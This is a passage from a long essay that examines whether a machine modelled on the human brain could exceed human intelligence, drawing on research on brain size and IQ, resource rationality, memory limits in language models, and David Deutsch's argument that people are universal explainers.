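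These objections would save the premise only if the losses were very large. If they removed three quarters of the lead, the simple model would still leave about 11 standard deviations, and Hsu's version with rare variants would leave 7.5, both more than the 6.7 expected of the best person in history. The objections make the size of the possible gain unknowable for now, but they give no reason to think it is zero.

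### What an improvement may cost

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig ask why people haven't evolved better memory or attention, if more of either would simply be good. They argue that mental abilities settle at levels where the drawbacks of a further gain outweigh its benefits. They distinguish drawbacks for the task that the ability serves from drawbacks for other tasks.

Attention is an example of the first kind. A mind working on a problem must decide how long to pursue one idea before trying another, and switching too soon or too late wastes time. Hills and Hertwig give an example in which each idea yields less and less as one stays with it, and each switch takes five seconds. Staying for about three seconds works best. Staying for ten lowers the overall yield per second by about a third, and staying for only one lowers it by more than a quarter.

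So a drug that increases focus should help people who have too little and may harm those who already have enough. Some experiments fit this. In one, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only in participants with lower IQs. In another, amphetamine helped weak performers on a test of creative association and made strong ones worse.

An exceptional memory can have the second kind of drawback. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at recognising faces because he noticed and remembered every change of expression. Savants, who have one spectacular skill, often do poorly at much else. Researchers have induced savant-like skills in healthy volunteers by temporarily disrupting part of the brain with magnetic pulses, which suggests that ordinary processing had been suppressing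 those skills.

Hills and Hertwig say that the human mind can be improved, but that a mind enhanced in every domain is extremely unlikely.

Von Neumann's abilities suggest that extraordinary memory does not always damage abstract thinking. He was among the best abstract thinkers of the century, and according to a colleague whom Hsu quotes, he once recited the first chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* from memory until asked to stop after ten or fifteen minutes. More generally, people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. If trade-offs explained most differences between people, they would tend to do badly on the others.

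The two views fit together if most differences between people come from small faults, as in Grace's comparison with broken machines. Removing a fault can improve many abilities at once without a trade-off, just as mending a fuel leak improves both a car's range and its safety. An engineer has to choose between speed and economy only once the faults are gone. On this reading, Hills and Hertwig describe the limit of a faultless human mind, while Hsu describes how far every actual person falls short of that. The drug experiments provide little evidence about the size of this gap, because a stimulant changes one aspect of how a brain works without repairing its faults.

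### The physics of a larger brain

Besides mending faults, one could go past the human range by building a larger brain. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that size would help only up to a point. A brain consists mainly of grey matter, which contains the bodies of nerve cells and their local connections, and white matter, the long insulated fibres that link distant regions. As primate brains grow, white matter makes up more of each addition. Its share of the brain rises from 9% in the pygmy marmoset to about 35% in humans, and Hofman expects it to reach half in a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, about twice the size of ours.

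Large brains are less well connected than small ones, despite having so much wiring. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compares primate brains across a 350-fold range of sizes and reports that larger ones have proportionally fewer connections, especially over long distances, so a signal between two regions tends to pass through more regions on the way.

Faster signals would compensate, but a nerve fibre generally has to be thicker to carry signals faster. In Scientific American's *How Physics Limits Intelligence* (2011), the science writer Douglas Fox writes that thicker fibres push the parts of the brain further apart, so signals have further to go. Thinner fibres would save space but are unreliable. A nerve signal depends on tiny gates in the fibre's wall, called ion channels, which sometimes open at random. Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that one random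 opening makes no difference in a fibre of ordinary width but would often set off a false signal in a much thinner one.

Hofman estimates that processing capacity would peak at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, roughly two and a half times that of the human brain, and decline beyond it. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that human evolution has nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. The estimate extends a trend among living primates to sizes that no primate has reached, so the exact figure is unreliable. But if it is even roughly right, the human brain is well short of the limit for its kind of tissue.

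### Do larger brains make people more intelligent?

Among living people, brain size correlates weakly with intelligence test scores. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This means brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. The first study to use brain scans had found 0.51, but later and larger studies found weaker correlations. The estimate also depends on which studies researchers include and how they correct the results. Reasonable choices gave values from 0.10 to 0.37, and Gignac and Bates had earlier argued for 0.40, based on healthy people who took the best tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation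 of 0.276 in a single sample of 18,426 people from the UK Biobank, a large medical database.

A correlation between brain size and test scores need not mean that a larger brain makes a person more intelligent. Well-fed children in prosperous families might grow larger brains and, for separate reasons, do better on tests. Comparing siblings removes much of this family influence, because they share a home. Early sibling studies, each with fewer than a hundred people, found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, used two much larger samples and found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation within families of 0.18 for brain volume and 0.19 for head circumference.

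Genetic data can also help test whether brain size affects intelligence. If it does, variants that enlarge the brain should also raise intelligence, but many variants that raise intelligence should have no effect on brain size. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that match this pattern. The 24 variants most strongly linked to brain volume all affected IQ in the same direction. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to IQ, only 62% affected brain volume in the same direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Lee and Morris call the link between brain volume and IQ "probably causal", but note that the pattern weakens in larger genetic studies and suggest that volume may stand in for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions.

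Others find that brain size and cognitive ability influence each other. Korologou-Linden, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, used genetic variants as a kind of natural experiment, because chance determines which variants a child inherits. They estimated that raising intracranial volume by one standard deviation raises cognitive ability by 0.22, and that raising ability by one standard deviation raises volume in childhood by 0.40. The second result is less secure because some of the variants chosen to represent ability explained more of the variation in brain size than in ability, and the association weakened when the researchers left those out.

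Even if the whole correlation is causal, brain size alone has only a small effect on intelligence. Men have larger brains than women on average, yet their average intelligence differs very little, if at all. A generous assumption is that each standard deviation of brain volume, about 120 cubic centimetres, adds between 0.18 and 0.24 standard deviations of IQ all the way up to Hofman's peak. An average person whose brain was enlarged to 3,500 cubic centimetres would then have an IQ of roughly 145 to 165, which is still within the human range, though a person who started at 160 would exceed it. This extrapolation is as speculative as Hsu's, but it suggests that how well a brain works matters more than its size.

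### Why hasn't it evolved already?

Hills and Hertwig's puzzle can be used to test any proposed improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a proposed change would make us better, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They meant it for drugs and genetic changes. A change is suspect until someone gives a good answer, which removes one reason to expect a hidden drawback.

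They accept three kinds of answer. Circumstances may have changed, so that a trade-off that suited hunter-gatherers no longer suits us. Evolution may have been unable to produce the trait. Or we may value the trait even though it never helped anyone leave more descendants.

All three answers could apply to a machine with a human-like mind. The first is changed circumstances. Bostrom and Sandberg observe that the brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If consumption rose in proportion to volume, a brain at Hofman's peak would need about 30 watts more, or roughly 600 extra kilocalories of food a day. Needing that much more food could have killed a forager in a bad season. Supplying a computer with an extra 30 watts would cost less per day than a cup of coffee.

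Walking upright limits the size of the birth canal, which limits the size of a newborn's head. A longer childhood would have let the brain grow more after birth, but children would then have depended for more years on adults who might die. Birth does not limit a machine's size, and its designers can keep it running for as long as its training takes.

Bostrom and colleagues give silicon chips as an example of something evolution could not produce. Chips might have been useful in a skull, but no organism could grow them. Evolution can also get stuck. It proceeds by small changes, each of which must be beneficial on its own, so it cannot reach a better design if the designs in between are worse. A human engineer can make all the changes at once. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that raises the expected number of descendants by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to spread from one in ten thousand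 individuals to half of the population. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, most of the time our species has existed.

The third answer applies to much of what people want from an intelligent machine. Being able to prove theorems did not lead our ancestors to have more children. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly small neurological changes might greatly improve skill in formal mathematics and literacy, even at the expense of smell or navigation, because there has been little selection for those skills in particular.

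Some changes do not pass the test. A drug that replaces sleep would be attractive if sleep only saved energy, but sleep has other functions that scientists poorly understand. Until they understand them, nobody can say whether a machine that closely copied the brain could do without sleep. Passing the test shows only that evolution's failure to make a change is no evidence against it, not that the change would work.

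### Which limits would follow the design into a computer?

Some of these limits come from living tissue, so a machine made of something else would not have them, but a faithful copy would still have the limits that come from the problems a mind has to solve or from the way its parts fit together.

| Limit | Where it comes from | In a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the head at birth | Birth canal | Gone |
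| Food for the brain | Scarcity in the past | Becomes an electricity bill |
| Noise in thin fibres | Ion channels opening at random | Gone, unless designers simulate it |
| Slow signals | Thickness and length of fibres | Much reduced |
| Growing share of wiring | Number of connections between parts | Remains in another form |
| When to give up on an idea | The structure of search problems | Remains, but is less costly |
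| Detail against generalisation | How memory supports abstraction | Uncertain |
| Sleep | Only partly known | Uncertain |

Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* traces the limits that disappear to the nature of neurons and the noisy chemistry by which they communicate. Removing these limits barely reduces a machine's likeness to people. Nobody thinks that being born by caesarean section or eating more makes a person's mind less human. This counts against the second premise of the limit claim, that nobody can remove the limits of the human design without losing the likeness.

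Signal speed is a harder case. In a detailed simulation of a brain, a programmer could shorten the delay between two neurons. But the brain's timing may depend on its delays, so shortening only some of them could stop the copy from working. Shortening all of them by the same factor, and speeding up every other process to match, avoids the problem because it only makes the whole mind run faster.

Wiring would also limit a machine. Computers use time and energy to move data between processors, and a network in which everything connects to everything else becomes unmanageable as it grows, in both computers and brains. But engineers have more options than evolution did. They can place the parts metres apart, cool them with water, and send signals between them at a large fraction of the speed of light, while the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second.

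A machine made of any material would still face the attention problem, because it too has to decide when to abandon an idea, but it could lose less time to a wrong decision. In Hills and Hertwig's example, switching takes five seconds. If a machine could switch in half a second, the best policy would be to spend about one second on each idea instead of three, and the yield per second would nearly triple.

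How a mind uses its memories determines whether perfect memory interferes with generalisation. Shereshevskii apparently could not set the details aside. A machine could keep an exact record separate from the general patterns it learns, and consult the record only when it needed a detail. People already do something similar with photographs, and owning thousands of pictures of a friend does not make the friend harder to recognise.

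## Which features of human thinking come from human limits?

A machine can avoid the limits imposed by slow nerve fibres and a narrow birth canal and still think much as people do, but other limits may have shaped human thought itself. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that people learn, plan and talk as they do because they have little time, little computing power and no direct way to share what is in their heads. If so, a machine without those limits need not think like a person. That would support the limit claim's second premise, that nobody can remove the limits without losing the likeness to human thought.

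### Three limits and what they explain

People have to learn from few examples. Even a long life contains less than a million hours, and someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive to see them all. Learning from so little data requires inductive biases, which are influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. A child who hears the word "giraffe" once, at the zoo, assumes that it applies to other animals of that shape and not to everything tall. Machines need such biases less because their developers can usually get more data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion words and pieces of words, which would take a person about 5,000 years to say without pausing.

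The length of a life also affects how long exploration is worthwhile. Trying an unfamiliar restaurant makes more sense on the first night of a month's stay than on the last, because the visitor has more time to use what they learn. By the same reasoning, people should explore most in childhood and later rely on what they know. A machine built to run for a thousand years would have reason to keep exploring for centuries.

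Each person has only one brain, which limits their computing power, so people divide problems into parts and set subgoals. Griffiths's example is the Rubik's cube. Twenty moves are enough to solve it from any starting position, but finding such a short solution takes a lot of computation, and the solution has little structure that a person could remember. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences of moves and work towards subgoals, such as completing one side first. The whole method fits in a short booklet. Similarly, Go experts have called some AI moves alien because they could not tell what the moves were for. The AI systems had chosen them for a slight expected advantage many moves later, without using subgoals.

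People also cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. If a tiger eats someone, whatever that person had learned about tigers is lost unless they told somebody, whereas engineers could copy a machine's record of the attack into a hundred other machines. Griffiths regards teaching and language, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations, as ways around this limit. A machine that could transfer its knowledge directly might have neither teaching nor language.

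These explanations show why a mind with human limits benefits from subgoals, teaching and language, but not that a mind without those limits would lack them. Griffiths accepts that all vertebrates share the three limits, yet no other vertebrate has a language like ours, so the limits cannot produce language on their own. Language does not require the limits either. A language model does not need language to pass on its knowledge, because developers can copy everything it has learned to another computer. It has language because it learned from the writing of people who did need it.

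A machine would need the whole set of human traits only if it faced all three limits at once. Griffiths suggests a space probe as an example, since it would have to act alone with little power and a slow radio link to Earth.

### How much thinking is worth its cost?

Resource rationality is the theory that human thinking makes near-optimal use of limited time and computation. It makes Griffiths's argument more exact, because one can calculate how the best way to think changes as computing gets cheaper. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best way of thinking about a problem as the one that maximises expected benefit minus expected cost:

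h* = argmax { E[u(result) | h] − E[cost(h)] }, over every h in H

Here H is the set of ways of thinking that a particular brain can carry out, and h is one of them. u(result) is the value of the decision that h leads to, and cost(h) is the value of whatever else the mind could have done with the same time and attention. E is the average over everything that might happen, and h* is the way of thinking that scores highest. The classical theory of rational choice includes only the first term, u(result), so it implies that people should keep thinking for as long as more thought might improve the decision. People do not work out this formula before each choice, but Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, learning and development have already produced good methods for most of the decisions people face.

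*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) applies this idea to a mind that decides by imagining how things might turn out. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel imagines the traffic and notes which route would be faster, then perhaps imagines it again. Each imagined case is a sample, and the driver takes the route that was faster in most of the samples.

Suppose each sample favours the better route 70% of the time, independently of the others. A driver who takes one sample is right 70% of the time. With three samples, the driver is right if all three favour the better route (0.7³, or 34.3%) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%), for a total of 78%. With five samples, the driver is right 84% of the time.

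Now suppose the right choice earns 100 points, the wrong one earns nothing, and some points are deducted for the time each sample takes. The table gives the expected score for three drivers who think at different speeds.

| Samples | Chance of being right | Slow thinker (5 points a sample) | Ten times faster (0.5 points) | A hundred times faster (0.05 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | **65.0** | 69.5 | 70.0 |
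| 3 | 78% | 63.4 | 76.9 | 78.3 |
| 5 | 84% | 58.7 | 81.2 | 83.4 |
| 15 | 95% | 20.0 | **87.5** | 94.2 |
| 37 | 99.5% | −85.5 | 81.0 | **97.6** |

The slow thinker should stop after one sample, the next driver after 15 and the fastest after 37. All three follow the same rule, but the slow thinker takes the worse route 30% of the time and may choose differently on different days, while the fastest almost always makes the same, correct choice.

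People are more like the slow thinker. In an experiment that Vul and colleagues discuss, participants guessed the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The middle guess was close to what someone with full statistics on baking times would have said. But individual guesses were scattered much like single cases drawn from those statistics, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. As computing gets cheaper, a machine using the same method could draw thousands of samples for each guess, which would remove this scatter and make its guesses look less human.

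Extra thinking does not help with every kind of uncertainty. In the model that Vul and colleagues use, the route that is better on average may still be worse on a given day. If the bridge is faster on 70% of days like this one, a driver who always chooses it is right 70% of the time and cannot do better by thinking longer. A driver who decides from one sample is right 58% of the time, and one who uses five is right 63% of the time, so there is less to gain from a faster mind. Taking one sample is often the best policy even for people who could take more. If a mistake loses as much as a success gains, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample.

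Some well-known errors may also be a sensible response to having few samples. *Humans* (Griffiths, 2019) gives this explanation for why people overestimate the risk of plane crashes and shark attacks. Suppose someone deciding whether to play Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, imagines each outcome as often as it would really occur. They would have to imagine 38 rounds to have a 99.9% chance of picturing the fatal one at least once. Imagining terrible outcomes more often than they happen is quicker and safer, but it makes people too afraid of sharks. A machine that could run a million simulations before deciding whether to swim would not need to exaggerate the danger.

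Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, meaning how well they use their limited time and computing power. They report that people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time spent, but agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. If some human habits are not the best response to any limit, there is no particular reason to expect a human-like machine to lose them when it has more computing power.

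### Does a better memory make a machine less human-like?

Human working memory is small, and its contents soon fade. Language models don't have these limits, so researchers can use them to test how a model's likeness to the human mind changes as its memory improves.

People read predictable words faster than surprising ones. Researchers can therefore compare how well a model predicts each word of a text with how long people spend on it. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word also matched human reading times better, but then the relation reversed. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that the models had begun to predict words better than human readers because they remember more than people do.

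Part of the difference is in long-term memory. A child encounters at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while the language model Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Such a model predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a word many readers would not expect.

Language models also differ from people in short-term memory. A model has exact access to tens of thousands of earlier words or more, and interference between them seems to affect it much less than it affects people. People have trouble with the sentence "The old man the boat", which means that old people operate the boat, because they take "man" for a noun and have to start again. Judging by models' predictions, the sentence should be only mildly difficult, possibly because models can track several readings at once. When researchers restrict a model's access to earlier words,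 its predictions often match human reading better.

This is the best evidence so far for the second premise. On one measure, models that surpassed people became less like them, and adding a limit restored some of the likeness. But these models don't have a human architecture, and nobody has removed a limit from a machine that does. Oh and Linzen also describe the existing evidence as preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts that were not designed to test memory.

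More knowledge does not always make a model less like people. Training a model on some biology and physics textbooks brought its predictions closer to how people who knew those subjects read. The match got worse only with too much of this training.

Adding a human limit to a machine does not reliably make it behave like a human. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained small language models whose memory of earlier words faded with distance. These models predicted human reading times less accurately than otherwise identical models with perfect memory. Some studies that found the opposite had added the limit to an already trained model and adjusted the limit to fit the reading times, which may explain the disagreement.

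### Do limits help a mind to learn?

If human limits help people to learn, removing them might make a machine less capable as well as less human. In *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning* (1990), the psychologist Elissa Newport observes that the later in childhood people first meet a language, the less well they end up knowing it. One explanation she considers is that language learning gets worse because other mental abilities grow. On this view, which became known as "less is more", a small child can take in only short pieces of speech and so has fewer possible patterns to sort through. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) cites experiments that fit this view, in which children who heard inconsistent grammar tended to turn it into regular rules, while adults did not.

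Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network has to remember that the subject was "boys" even though "dogs" came later. When the network had its full memory from the start, it failed to learn the language. Elman then started again and wiped the network's memory after every three or four words. He lengthened this window in stages to six or seven words and finally stopped wiping the memory. This time the network learned the language from sentences of full complexity. He called this "starting small", and suggested that a restricted memory helps because it limits early learning to the simplest patterns. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) mentions that a short memory might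 also help by forcing a learner to group words into chunks it can store.

Rohde and Plaut later could not reproduce the effect. In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), they compared networks that began with simple sentences with networks that faced the full language from the start. They trained 240 networks on six versions of the language. Those that began with the full language did better overall, and starting with simple sentences was not an advantage in any version. Rohde and Plaut used different training settings from Elman's, including much larger initial connection strengths. They argue that such networks learn simple patterns first without any help. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), they found that limiting the networks' memory was also unnecessary, and that it became a hindrance as they made the language more like English.

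*More is more in language learning* (2019), a review of the research, finds "little-to-no evidence" that limited mental capacity helps anyone learn a language. People with greater capacity tend to learn first and second languages better, and reduced capacity is associated with language disorders in childhood.

Thamma and Heilbron's experiments give the idea some support. They trained models on 10 million words, about as many as a child hears in the first two to five years. The models did worse when their memory of each word began to fade immediately. They did slightly better when they kept the last few words perfectly and only older words faded, and their accuracy on a grammar test rose by about one percentage point. With 100 million words, the gain was 2.3 points. Thamma and Heilbron suggest that fading helps because most of the words that matter for predicting the next one are nearby, and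 a model with little data benefits from having this built in. They expect the advantage to shrink in models trained on billions of words, which can learn this pattern from the data.

So a memory limit may help a machine that has to learn from as little language as a child does, but the limit may not have to be permanent. Even in Elman's experiment, the network that succeeded ended its training with unrestricted memory.

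### The dilemma about likeness

A defender of the limit claim can turn Griffiths's argument into a dilemma. If designers keep the human limits, those limits restrict the machine's ability, but if they remove them, the machine no longer thinks as people do, so its achievements do not count against the claim. This makes the claim true by definition if a machine must share human limits to count as thinking like a person. Under a looser standard of likeness, removing the limits could refute the claim.

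If a human-like machine must give the same answers as people and make the same mistakes, then it is limited to human levels of intelligence by definition. A machine that chose the wrong route less often than people do, for example, would not count as human-like.

A machine isn't human-like just because it follows the same rule as people, which is to make the best use of whatever computing it has. Griffiths proposes this rule for any realistic agent, whether person or computer, so by that standard every well-designed machine would be human-like. The driver who takes 37 samples would then be as human-like as the one who takes a single sample, and the claim would be false.

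A more useful standard is for the machine to use human methods. It would learn from few examples, set subgoals, imagine possible outcomes and explain itself in words. People keep these methods when their resources change. Lieder and Griffiths note that as the rewards for a correct choice rise, people guess less and pick the likelier option more consistently. Someone who learns calculus also still thinks like a human being. In the discussion after Griffiths's 2019 talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that teaching someone calculus changes their mental resources, and Griffiths agreed that this could change their strategies.

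These methods would also remain useful if computing became cheaper, provided that the problems were hard enough. In a game with 30 legal moves at each turn, a machine that searches every possibility needs about a billion times more computing to look six moves further ahead. Vul and colleagues note that just six variables could be causally related in more than three million ways. A machine with vastly more computing power than a brain could solve a Rubik's cube without subgoals, but it would still need subgoals to plan a city's transport or prove a difficult theorem. It could use human methods on problems too hard for any human, which would refute the claim without making the machine alien.

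The dilemma works only if a machine must stop resembling people before it surpasses the most able humans, and Griffiths's argument doesn't show that it must. People already differ in working memory, and nobody regards those with more of it as less human in how they think. A machine with slightly more working memory than the best of them would differ less from that person than that person does from the average. The reading studies also suggest that a machine can still resemble people after a limit is removed. Thamma and Heilbron note that better language models kept matching human readers more closely until they had learned from about two billion words and pieces of words, many times more than a child hears by the age of 12.

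## Can any mind understand things that humans cannot?

David Deutsch argues that no mind, whatever its design, could understand something that humans could not. But he accepts that machines could think much faster than people and remember far more, so his argument is much weaker support than it seems for the claim that machines modelled on the human mind would be limited to human levels of intelligence.

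Deutsch makes the case in his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* and his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, both of which rely on a fact about computers.

### What makes a computer universal

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Each table defines a different machine, such as one that adds numbers or one that sorts names. Turing showed that a single "universal" machine could do the work of all the others. An operator writes another machine's table on its tape, and the universal machine looks up each rule and carries it out.

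A few simple operations are enough for this, because more complicated ones can be built from them. A chip that can add but has no circuit for multiplying can still multiply 6 by 4 by adding four sixes. It takes more steps than a chip with the circuit but gets the same answer. Universality concerns which computations a machine can do, not how quickly it does them.

In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch gives the example of his washing machine. Fifty years ago, its electronics could only have run a washing machine. General-purpose chips then became so cheap that manufacturers now take a universal computer and program it to wash clothes. No real computer is perfectly universal, because its memory is finite and it eventually breaks down. Deutsch answers that a real computer still behaves exactly like the ideal machine on any task within those limits.

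### From computing to understanding

Deutsch holds that all thinking is computation. A universal computer can perform any computation that a physical object can, and a brain is a physical object, so some program would make a computer think as a person does. Brains can also carry out the elementary operations of computation, so a brain could run any program that an AGI runs. Deutsch concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", both of which technology can equalise.

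Deutsch calls this the hardware half of his argument in a 2022 podcast interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*. The other half is about whether some explanatory ideas would remain closed to people however much memory they had. The astrophysicist Martin Rees thinks parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from *The Beginning of Infinity*. If Rees means that our brains are too slow or too small, Deutsch answers, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If he means that no such help would be enough, he is saying that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considers equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

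Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that understanding comes from guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and that every thinking being has to create knowledge this way. He suspects that humans acquired this ability in a single jump, and that it therefore has no higher levels for another species or a machine to reach. This doesn't guarantee that people will understand everything, because a universal computer comes with almost no knowledge built in and somebody still has to create the rest.

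### Is running a program the same as understanding it?

A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program by hand without knowing what it is for. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* imagines working out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, in an endless notebook. They could get the right answer and still be unable to make sense of it. Another says he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, in kindergarten without knowing why he was doing it.

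Suppose an alien physicist has ideas no human can follow. Given a full description of the alien's brain and an extremely long time, a person could simulate it on paper. If anything then understood the alien's physics, it would be the simulated alien. The person would only be copying symbols, like someone who answers letters in Chinese from a rulebook without knowing the language. So even if a human brain can run an AGI's program, the human may not be able to think the AGI's thoughts.

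Deutsch's examples support this distinction. The chip in his washing machine is universal but understands nothing. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), a conversation with Sam Harris, Deutsch guesses that a chimpanzee's brain could hold the program of a creative person if surgeons could rewire it finely enough. The result would be a person with a chimpanzee's brain, but hardly anyone would conclude that chimpanzees can understand quantum theory. If a human needed the same operation to understand the alien, it would be just as odd to say that humans could already understand the alien's physics.

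He does not think a human would need the operation, because people in effect reprogram themselves whenever they learn, whereas a chimpanzee cannot acquire the program by itself. So the argument depends on people being universal explainers, which the theory of computation does not establish.

The comparison with the supernatural does not establish it either. A truth could be beyond us for natural reasons, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch's better reply is that chimpanzees cannot explain anything at all, so the gap between them and us is no evidence of a similar gap above us. But this reply depends on the single jump, which he only "tentatively" assumes in *The Beginning of Infinity*.

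He also argues that anyone who calls something impossible must explain why. Mathematicians can do this for undecidable propositions, which can be neither proved nor disproved. Even if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, he told Patel, physicists could still call the function f(x) and study its properties, although they could not calculate its values. It is fair to demand an explanation from someone who is certain that human understanding has a limit, but Rees says only that it may have one, and he does not need a proof to say that.

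The science journalist John Horgan thinks evolution probably limits what humans can understand. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, he writes that we evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Physicists accept quantum mechanics because it predicts experimental results so well, but he says most of them cannot make sense of it. Deutsch makes sense of it by supposing that every possible outcome happens in some universe, but Horgan questions whether this counts as an explanation when so few physicists find it compelling.

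Horgan's point about evolution is weaker than it looks, because we didn't evolve to do calculus either, and millions of teenagers learn it. Our origins make it unsurprising if some things are beyond us, but we can't tell from them what those things are or whether there are any.

### How much help may a person have?

An explanation that took more than a lifetime to read would be too long for an unaided human. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a blog post about Deutsch, says that inferring equal ability from universality is a category mistake. Two computers can both be universal even if one runs out of memory on a task that the other finishes.

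Deutsch replies that people have been adding to their memory and speed since they invented writing, and that brain implants will eventually add more. In the forum discussion, one participant doubts that the person using these additions is still the one who understands. When Einstein said "My pencil and I are more clever than I", the important results at least went back into his head, where he could reason with them further, which nobody can do with a page of output they can't take in. The same participant accepts that if engineers added to a brain slowly enough, the additions would come to feel like part of the mind, and the later self could understand anything, though it might be unable to explain it to the person who existed before the additions. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* goes further and argues that someone so radically augmented would have a different kind of intelligence.

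Deutsch's claim therefore means different things depending on which aids he allows. It is false if he allows none, because some explanations are too long for an unaided human to understand, and close to trivial if he allows unlimited aids. In Patel's interview, Deutsch responds to the idea that love or mathematical insight might need special hardware that some minds lack. He says an artificial device could compute the same signals as the missing part, so engineers could add it. By that standard, a chimpanzee with enough added hardware could also understand quantum theory.

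The claim is most informative if it allows people the aids they already use, such as teaching, notation and computers. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025) defends a claim of similar scope. It distinguishes universality, which is competence at every possible task, from generality, which is the capacity to become competent in new areas by learning. People demonstrably have generality, and they extend it by moving some of their thinking into outside systems such as algebra. This is good evidence that human understanding can keep growing for a long time, but it does not show that it could reach everything.

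Patel raises differences between people as a problem for the idea that everyone is a universal explainer. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, and people at that level may be unable to total a bank deposit slip. If the idea is right, these people could learn quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, apart from those with brain damage. He compares them to a friend who is mentally able to learn Mandarin and would like to speak it, but will never want it enough to do the work.

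Patel replies that identical twins raised apart have similar IQs, which suggests that the differences are partly physical. Deutsch thinks the twins might score alike because they share some feature, such as their appearance, that leads adults to treat them alike without noticing it. That is possible, but it does not fit well with the finding, described earlier, that the sibling with the larger brain tends to score slightly higher. Deutsch's thesis requires only that slow and fast learners could understand exactly the same things given unlimited time, which might be true even if they differ physically.

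### When speed matters as much as kind

People have limited time, so if an idea took ten thousand years of study to understand, no human could ever understand it. A mind that worked a million times as fast would need less than four days. For anyone alive, this difference in speed would be as hard to overcome as a difference in kind.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that even when we know something is computable, how efficiently it can be computed is more than a practical matter. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Deutsch gives Patel the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. He says we could not solve some versions of it in the age of the universe.

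Finding the shortest route through a set of cities also shows how little speed can help. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would take about two years to try every route through 20 cities. A computer a million times as fast could handle only 24 cities in the same time. Programs with better methods can find the shortest route through hundreds of cities on ordinary machines. On problems like this, a good method matters far more than speed, which fits Deutsch's view that the important differences between minds are differences in knowledge. Still, a faster mind has more time to look for good methods.

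Harris worries that if we created artificial teenagers that thought a million times as fast as we do, then in a week they would have had about 20,000 years to develop plans and values of their own. Deutsch replies that they would first have been thinking for only one year, and we could catch up with them then. Technology that makes minds slightly faster will come before technology that makes them vastly faster, and people will be able to add it to their brains too.

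Harris asks what would happen if superhuman AI turned out to be easier to build than the implants. Deutsch finds this implausible but does not rule it out. When Harris presses him, Deutsch separates what must be so from what is "available to us if we play our cards right". The theory of computation belongs to the first category, and the idea that human brains will keep pace with machines belongs to the second. So far brains have not kept pace, because computers have become billions of times faster since the 1940s while neurons have not sped up.

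In Walker's discussion, Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker agree that a fast mind would be held back because much knowledge has to come from experiments. A clinical trial takes as long as the disease does, however quickly the researcher thinks. This would slow a machine down in medicine, but not in pure mathematics.

### What is left of the limit claim

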